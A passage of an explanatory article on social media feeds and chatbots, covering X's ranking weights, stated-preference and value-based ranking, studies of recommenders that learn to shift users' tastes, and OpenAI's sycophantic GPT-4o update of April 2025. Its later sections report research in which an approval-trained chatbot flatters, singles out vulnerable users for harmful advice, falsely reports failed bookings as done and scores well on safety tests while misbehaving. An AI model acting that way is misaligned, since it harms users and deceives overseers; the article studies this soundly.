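Outsiders can at least inspect the change, because X's August code release included the weights. Researchers had complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the code released in January 2026 was of little use for understanding the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes what seems to be Bier's fix. A predicted reply normally has a weight of 5. If the user and the poster follow each other, X adds 15, which makes the weight 20. The boost is therefore fourfold, and "15x" probably refers to the amount added. It applies only to original posts,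 not to replies or reposts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score.

With these weights, and a like again worth 1, the stranger's jibe scores 0.30. The friend's photo would score 0.20 without the bonus and scores 0.50 with it. The fix raises friends' posts above the ragebait, so it helps only if friends have posted something the user is likely to reply to. The formula also gives the same bonus for a quarrel with a friend as for a chat, so a friend who posts ragebait benefits too. The rule against reply-seeking posts that Mick found in the December code would help with this, if it is active.

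The rest of the design still relies on behaviour. By August, the model was making about sixty predictions for each post, such as whether the user would copy its link, mute its author or open the author's profile, and how many seconds they would spend looking at it. A press of the "not interested" button is the closest thing to a statement of what the user wants among the predictions that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists. The code does reserve the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey.

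### Ranking by what users say

If ranking by behaviour is the problem, one remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed using answers they had already collected. For each participant, they scored about twenty posts, giving a post 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. They then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

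The simulated feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

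This finding weakens the hope that people are more fair-minded when they reflect. Agan and colleagues had found some support for that hope on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, and suggest that people's preference for their own party is partly considered.

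The simulation could rearrange only about twenty posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to ask for more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more posts from their own side. Ties are common with only three possible answers and about twenty posts, so the rule for breaking them can change the feed considerably.

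The tie-break interferes only modestly, because it never ranks a post above one that the user said they wanted more. But it applies a standard that users did not choose. This is paternalistic if the aim is to make users less angry for their own good, but not if the aim is to improve public debate.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ask users to choose values instead of judging posts one by one. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

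$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{19} \text{weight}_i \times \text{value}_i$$

Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and dominance to −0.5, and leaves everything else at 0. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick man, rated 5 for caring and 0 for dominance, scores 5. A post gloating over a rival's humiliation, rated 0 for caring and 6 for dominance, scores −3.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. In the first experiment, 141 X users filled in a values questionnaire, then saw their own feed ranked by a single value next to the same feed in X's order. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 users set the weights themselves, with sliders for anywhere from one value to all 19. They were right 63.4% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.6% with one value to 61.5% with several, but stayed above chance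 even when all 19 sliders were available.

Ranking posts by users' chosen values produced an order almost unrelated to X's engagement-based order. Across 188 feeds, the average agreement was 0.06 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), according to the team's project page. This means any two posts appeared in the same relative order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random shuffle. Neither this result nor users' ability to tell the two feeds apart shows which order leaves them better off.

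This is one of the least paternalistic corrections because users move the sliders themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a platform or a government could use the same system to set the weights for everyone.

### The echo-chamber objection

An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet only views they already hold. Milli's simulation suggests that a feed built on stated preferences could move people towards one. Because users have said they want such a feed, an objection to it has to appeal either to a good they overlook, such as having accurate beliefs about their opponents, or to the good of other people in their country. Bringing back the other side's posts to provide the good that users overlook would be epistemic paternalism.

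Epstein accepts the danger, and told a 404 Media reporter who asked about it that feeds in which everything matches one's values are "a very scary and dark reality". He speculated that many people would want a diverse feed if they stopped to think, but admitted that he had no data on this. Milli's participants did have time to think, and they mostly dropped the other side's posts, though they were judging particular posts and not diversity as a general aim. Ranking by values might help a little here, because values are not the same as opinions. Tolerance is one of the 19 values, and a post about caring can come from either party.

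The team makes a better reply in the Fast Company Middle East article, arguing that engagement ranking doesn't really free people from echo chambers. It shows them their opponents' posts without helping them make sense of what they see, and may increase polarisation. Milli's audit supports at least part of this, since people felt worse about the other side after reading the posts the algorithm picked. The other side's most infuriating posts are a poor guide to what it thinks. Epstein and colleagues instead favour bridging content, meaning posts that appeal across political lines while still being relevant to what the user values.

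In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says he wants feeds that neither favour confrontation nor show people only what they agree with. Somebody has to decide where that balance lies, and a user who has asked for no posts from the other side will reject any balance that includes them. A platform could offer bridging posts as a setting, or use them only to break ties, as Milli and colleagues did with hostility. If it imposes them, it can defend the decision as a service to public life, but not as giving users what they asked for.

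Companies may also worry that ranking posts by what users say they want would reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down people's feeds on X did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts. Milli and colleagues call such early results far from conclusive.

### How far to trust the answers

All of these proposals depend on people knowing and reporting what they want. In the two studies of X, Milli's participants reported what they wanted to see on Twitter, whereas Epstein's described their values in life. A nurse who ranks caring as her highest value may open X for football gossip after a day of looking after patients. A feed full of gossip would fit her values badly by Epstein's measure, even though it is what she wanted to see.

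Jahanbakhsh and colleagues justify using general values by citing Schwartz's research, in which these values predict how people behave in many settings. In the second experiment, users who set the sliders for their own feeds often chose weights that matched their personal values. This is some evidence that people want their values reflected on X, but it doesn't rule out users like the nurse, whose preferred feed doesn't match their values.

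People asked what they want may also give the answer that sounds better. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to get around this by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. Americans in this age group said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds the participants built used more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. They cared about trustworthiness and diversity, but kept some posts because they were entertaining or suited the invented person.

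Building a feed for somebody else removes the temptation to flatter oneself, but it may introduce another bias, since people often choose more wholesome things for others than for themselves. The study also cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded four people who had no gap.

A user's answer about one post may not apply to the next. General questions avoid this problem but leave more to interpretation. For example, a language model may have to rate how much tolerance a joke expresses.

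A stronger test is to give people what they say they want and see how they feel afterwards. The 2023 experiment *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But when recommendations matched their ideal preferences, they felt better off and thought their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. These benefits are self-reported, and people who intend to come back do not always do so. If they did, a company could profit from recommendations that people click on less.

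## Whether feeds change what people want

Survey answers, like clicks, may already reflect the feed's influence. Someone who says in a survey that they want more videos about burglaries may want them only because their feed has shown them so many.

### Making users easier to predict

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a feed built to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing its users' preferences than by satisfying the ones they already have. Such a system gets more clicks from predictable users, because it can reliably find things they will click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The system could therefore push users towards the extremes even if nobody at the company intended it.

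Predictability helps only if it brings more clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing. But it can bring more clicks. Suppose a reader clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones, so that any feed of these articles gets a click half the time. If the reader came to click on 90% of right-wing articles and 10% of left-wing ones, the average across the two kinds would be the same, but a feed of only right-wing articles would get a click 90% of the time.

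For Russell's argument to describe a real feed, three things must hold:

- The system's training rewards clicks over many recommendations, not just the next one.
- What the system shows can change users' tastes.
- The change brings enough extra clicks to repay what it costs to bring about.

The second and third are connected. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system will often gain from changing people if it can influence them easily, but has little to gain if it has little effect on them.

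Suppose Ines clicks on 60% of the birdwatching videos in her feed and 10% of the videos about burglaries. Assume her clicks accurately reflect what she wants, which sets aside the problems of impulse and regret. Watching two burglary videos makes her anxious, and from then on she clicks on 90% of burglary videos and 20% of birdwatching ones.

| Videos shown | Expected clicks, birdwatching only | Expected clicks, burglaries only |
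|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

A system that maximises the chance of the next click always shows Ines birdwatching videos, because she has a 60% chance of clicking on them and a 10% chance of clicking on burglary videos. A system that maximises total clicks over six or more videos starts with burglaries. It loses about one click over the first two videos, but makes up for it with later clicks once Ines is anxious.

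### Simulated systems that learned to do it

Engineers usually build systems of the second type with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward. In a feed, the reward is normally engagement. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "user tampering" for cases where such a system manipulates users' opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement.

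They distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper with users' opinions and one that has learned to. A system could learn to tamper if its recommendations affect users' opinions and some such effect would increase its expected reward. To test whether it has, one would compare it with a system trained in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on users' tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting its influence. This definition does not require the system to have intentions or to understand what an opinion is.

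Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a small recommender on five simulated users. It recommended 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed that seeing the other side's articles makes partisans keener on their own side's, as some studies of social media have found. For example, a strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, which could rise to 75%, and a 10% chance of clicking on any other.

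For left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend about the first quarter of the session testing centrist and left-wing articles to identify their politics. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not shift.

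The manipulation gained the system very little. A crude alternative did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one did nearly as well. The result is also mildly reassuring, because a company that noticed the problem could rule out the manipulative strategy with little loss in performance.

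Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which let the recommender get more engagement from them, much as Russell supposes. The researchers scored each recommender by how well its choices suited users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

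| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender did best on the standard closest to engagement and worst on the other two. The version in the last row optimised a combination of all three standards, which in effect penalised it for moving users' preferences away from where they started or where they would have drifted without it. It produced somewhat less engagement but did much better on the other two standards.

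Unlike these researchers, a company cannot look up its users' true tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer tastes from past clicks and to predict, before a new recommender is launched, how it would change them. Using the model's estimates, they still ranked the ordinary and penalised far-sighted recommenders correctly. However, they had deliberately chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation. Both simulations show that a system can learn what Russell described when his conditions hold, but they do not show how often real feeds meet those conditions.

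### Looking only one click ahead

The obvious precaution is to train feeds on the next click alone. The extra clicks Ines would make once she became anxious then do not affect whether the system shows her the first burglary video. X's published formula, which scores each post on its own, is closer to this kind of system than to one that also counts later clicks. A feed trained on the next click can still change people by accident. If users with records like Ines's tend to click on burglary videos, it may show her some and make her anxious, but it does not select them because of that effect.

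It is also harder than it sounds to guarantee that a system looks only one step ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" when a system would score better by changing its users but cannot discover this through its training. They found that adding a second layer of training can reveal the incentive to the system.

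Their test was a simple game in which a program chooses each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating subtracts half a point in the current round and adds a whole point in the next. The researchers trained programs to maximise only the current round's score, so the programs should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. But when the researchers ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, the programs often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate gained the extra point in the next round, so they scored well and were copied. Each program was still trained only on the current round's score, but the selection favoured programs that scored well over time.

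In a simulated news site, the same kind of selection made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers changed too, because those who disliked the top article became less likely to return. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader was left. A site can therefore make its audience more predictable by losing unpredictable readers, without changing anyone's mind. Krueger and colleagues built both effects into the simulation, so their result measures how much the selection strengthened them, but not how large they are on real sites.

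Companies' launch tests could select in this way. Even if a ranking model optimises only for the next click, a company that keeps whichever versions raise activity will tend to keep one that happens to shift users' tastes in ways that lead to more clicks. The tests may be too short for tastes to change much, but some teams also have longer-term targets. This is an inference from the game, and Krueger and colleagues did not test it on a company.

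Short-sightedness harms users too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later leaves users disillusioned with the site. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps showing clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead has an incentive to stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A company therefore cannot remove every incentive to influence users just by choosing how far ahead its system looks.

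### Earlier, current or later preferences

Influence isn't always bad. People often go to teachers and therapists because they want to change. Anyone who says the burglary feed harms Ines has to choose which of her tastes to judge it by.

| Ten videos | Her original tastes | Her tastes at the time | Her changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching only | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Burglaries only | 1.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

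The birdwatching feed is better by a wide margin according to her original tastes, but the burglary feed is better by a wider margin according to her changed tastes. According to her tastes at the time of watching, birdwatching is narrowly better after five videos, but burglaries are better after ten.

Carroll and colleagues compare standards like these using the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to Bob as he is, and each later one is worth +100 to him after he has changed. A system that adds up his satisfaction at the time of each video therefore reaches a positive total with the third. An engagement-based feed trained by reinforcement learning uses roughly this standard, since users click according to their tastes at that moment.

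Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it ignores the earlier Bob's objections. Converting him is then worthwhile even if there is only one video. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is similar, and can reward flattery for the same reason.

Optimising for people's original preferences can trap them, even though it looks safer. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a milder version of the problem. A feed that kept using an old record of a user's tastes would serve them poorly if they became interested in politics without any prompting.

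Serving someone's original preferences can also make that person unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves only the original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Someone who values achievement over enjoyment might approve, but a hedonist would not.

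We cannot tell from the numbers alone which standard is right. Suppose the feed had started with celebrity gossip and led Ines to chemistry lessons she came to love. Every figure in the table could stay the same, and most people would call it a good education. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story in their example can make the same influence seem desirable.

They also propose a cautious rule that allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the user would consider at least as good as having no system. No version of the user then has grounds for complaint. But Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy videos, so the rule would not let the system do anything. It would also stop a teacher from teaching chemistry to a pupil who currently hates it, even if the pupil would later be grateful.

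A more promising idea is to ask people what they would like to want. Someone can enjoy gossip and wish they didn't, or find opera dull and hope to grow into it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for research on these "meta-preferences" and on how people want their preferences to change. Both could help distinguish permissible change from manipulation. The feed's effect on Ines is much easier to defend if she asked for local crime news knowing that it might worry her than if she would have objected to being made anxious.

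This can also help decide what counts as paternalism. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her some. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but on her own earlier instructions. An assistant that refused without such instructions would be interfering without her ever having consented.

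Meta-preferences solve only part of the problem, because a feed can change them too. After a month of burglary videos, Ines may be glad that somebody warned her about the danger. People also have no settled view about most of the ways they might change, such as becoming someone who follows local politics.

Someone must also decide which meta-preferences to trust. One option is to count only those a person would hold with full information and free from distorting influences. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences cannot determine what counts as full information or as a distortion, so the designer must judge what is good for people. Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have, raise the same difficulty. Appealing to meta-preferences therefore only postpones the judgement it was meant to spare the designer.

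### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Simulations cannot show how much feeds change real people. For some years, the best field evidence suggested that feeds changed political views very little. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

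Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a feed may change people lastingly when they first use it, in which case switching it off would not undo the change. They therefore tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, in an experiment on X that they ran independently of the company in the summer of 2023. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

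| Change compared with users who kept their feed (percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved opinion across all the questions about policies and current events slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations, but did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

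The accounts that people follow may explain the difference between the two directions. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. It increased the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and left the share of liberal posts almost unchanged, at about a third. Some users responded by following conservative activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed as well. At the end of the study, Gauthier and colleagues found about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm than in the chronological feeds of users who had not.

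Experiments in which people stop using a platform fit this explanation, because stopping also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Temporarily quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced people's political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

There are reasons for caution about the explanation. The findings about switching the algorithm on come from only the 1,206 participants who were using the chronological feed when the study began. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, these users had chosen to leave it, and they may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Many of these users had presumably seen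 the algorithmic feed before. If its effects last, it is a little surprising that seeing it again affected them, though the algorithm may have promoted different accounts by 2023.

The shift also seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure. The 2020 null results may have had the same cause as the null result on X, but this remains a conjecture until someone switches the algorithm on for Facebook users who have been using the site without it. Facebook and X also differ in what people use them for and in what their algorithms promote.

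### YouTube's rabbit holes

A similar dispute is about YouTube, where critics feared that recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" of gradually more extreme videos. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how much this happens. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence, on YouTube or in Google's search results, of filter bubbles, in which a system shows people an ever narrower range of content.

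These findings count against the simplest version of the fear, but they are weaker evidence that recommendations don't change tastes, because a study of what the site shows can miss changes in what viewers want. Someone who finds an extreme channel through a recommendation and subscribes to it will later reach its videos without any recommendation, much as X users kept following the activists they had added.

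Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that people have changed when only the mix of people has. A channel's audience can become more extreme because moderate viewers leave, as the readers of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site did. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who saw different recommendations.

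### Influence that nobody sought

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions. It does not show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because making users more conservative would lead them to click more later. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this, and their results have simpler explanations.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that opinions shifted as a by-product of promoting engaging posts. The posts that drew the most engagement at that time and place happened to be more conservative. A system that optimised only for the next click could have had this effect. Gauthier and colleagues also mention that a platform's effects can depend on its owner's preferences. If the company had favoured conservative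 posts on purpose, people would have sought the change and used the algorithm to produce it.

The results do not closely match Russell's prediction that feeds would push people towards the extremes either. Users in the experiment became no more partisan and no more hostile to the other party. They engaged more after switching to the algorithm, but that may be because its posts were more engaging from the start, so it does not show that the change in their opinions made them more profitable.

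Some of the changes may have been in beliefs rather than preferences. Someone who thinks less of Ukraine's president after learning a new fact about the war may still want the same things as before. The accounts that users chose to follow are more direct evidence of a change in what they wanted to see.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests that a company could get better evidence by comparing its system with one that gets no credit for clicks that come from changed tastes, and checking whether the two recommend different things to the same users. Outsiders cannot do this with surveys alone, because they need access to the training. The forecasts that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 instead estimate how a feed will change its users' tastes, whether or not the system gains anything from the change. That may matter more to someone like Ines.

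## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, hoping to make its default personality more intuitive and effective. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version instead flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was an extreme case of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an account of what had gone wrong, followed on 2 May by the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

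### An update that users liked

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals assess, among other things, whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of a user's earlier conversations.

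OpenAI first blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second account, it said that each change in the update had looked good on its own, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. The only warning came from experienced staff who chat with each new model before launch. Some of them said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the update.

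The trial with users was a weak check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot, so it relied on much the same proxy as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also win approval in the trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer but did not have this weakness.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good, and to test for sycophancy before each launch. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight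 and to announce even small updates. OpenAI admitted it had not paid enough attention to how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### How approval rewards flattery

Suppose Dana shows a chatbot the first chapter of her novel. An honest reply tells her that the opening drags and suggests which pages to cut. A flattering reply calls the chapter gripping. The company's main reward signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, but Dana has a 50% chance of giving the honest reply a thumbs-up and a 90% chance of giving one to the flattering reply. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the two replies score

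$$\text{honest} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w$$

Flattering replies score higher when *w* is above about 0.43. Training then makes them more common, and the model starts generating replies that flatter even more.

Under this formula, changes that pass their tests separately can also fail when combined. If *w* starts at 0.25 and two changes each add 0.1, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but lower after both. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights, but a similar effect would fit its second account.

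Dana gives her rating within seconds. The honest reply would benefit her months later, if an agent takes the book, and by then nobody is asking her about the chatbot. Even if someone did ask, it would be hard to tell which of her many conversations had helped. Her rating also leaves out everyone else the reply affects. If she had asked about a row with her sister, her sister could not have rated the reply.

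User approval still has some value as a signal. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Also, a writer about to abandon a first draft may need encouragement more than a list of cuts.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained almost entirely on user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that nearly always behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

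| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and give tips |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
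| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot learned these habits within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sound advice.

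Treating users differently in this way earns the most approval, because encouraging everyone would annoy 98% of users and giving everyone sound advice would displease the other 2%. The different treatment also makes the harm hard to find, since only about 20 in 1,000 conversations go wrong. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot scored the same as before its training.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting behaved little better, but its scores on standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting,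 filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Sometimes it reasoned that deceiving users was for their own benefit. They note that such text may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its answer. But the training had rewarded only approval, so these justifications are a reason not to accept a chatbot's own statement that it overrides people for their good.

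The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The effect also appeared in other models, but even the largest was small by today's standards. OpenAI's update combined user approval with other signals, and its flattery was obvious enough for the company to notice within two days. The incident therefore supports the general claim that training on user approval rewards flattery. It does not show that a chatbot in public use has learned to pick out vulnerable people, though that would be much harder to notice.

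Some vulnerable users have come to harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. According to the investigation, OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to make people use it more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Moore and colleagues, who found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. These cases cannot show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without a chatbot.

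### What flattery does to ordinary users

The evidence about milder effects is better. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorse what users do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had decided that the poster did in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

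The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated the flattering and critical answers about equally objective, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery.

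The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been by themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a more recent experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The popular model had about the same effects as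 the affirming one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The chatbot in its experiment used sycophantic language, yet people who consulted it made more similar choices on average, and more accurate ones where there was a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect. A chatbot that merely echoed each person's first leaning should instead have moved people with different leanings further apart.

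The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while the July paper is about the effect of consulting a chatbot at all. Consulting a flattering chatbot can be worse than consulting a critical one and still better than not consulting one. The subject probably matters too, since a quarrel with a sister affects people's self-image more than many other decisions do, and the July paper acknowledges that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

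Companies have since replaced many of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. OpenAI says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, is less sycophantic than its earlier models, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each company compares its new models with its own earlier ones, so these reports suggest that sycophancy is falling but don't provide a rate that can be compared across companies. Hall and Hart's result suggests that ordinary chatbots still tend to agree with users, at least when users bring them relationship problems.

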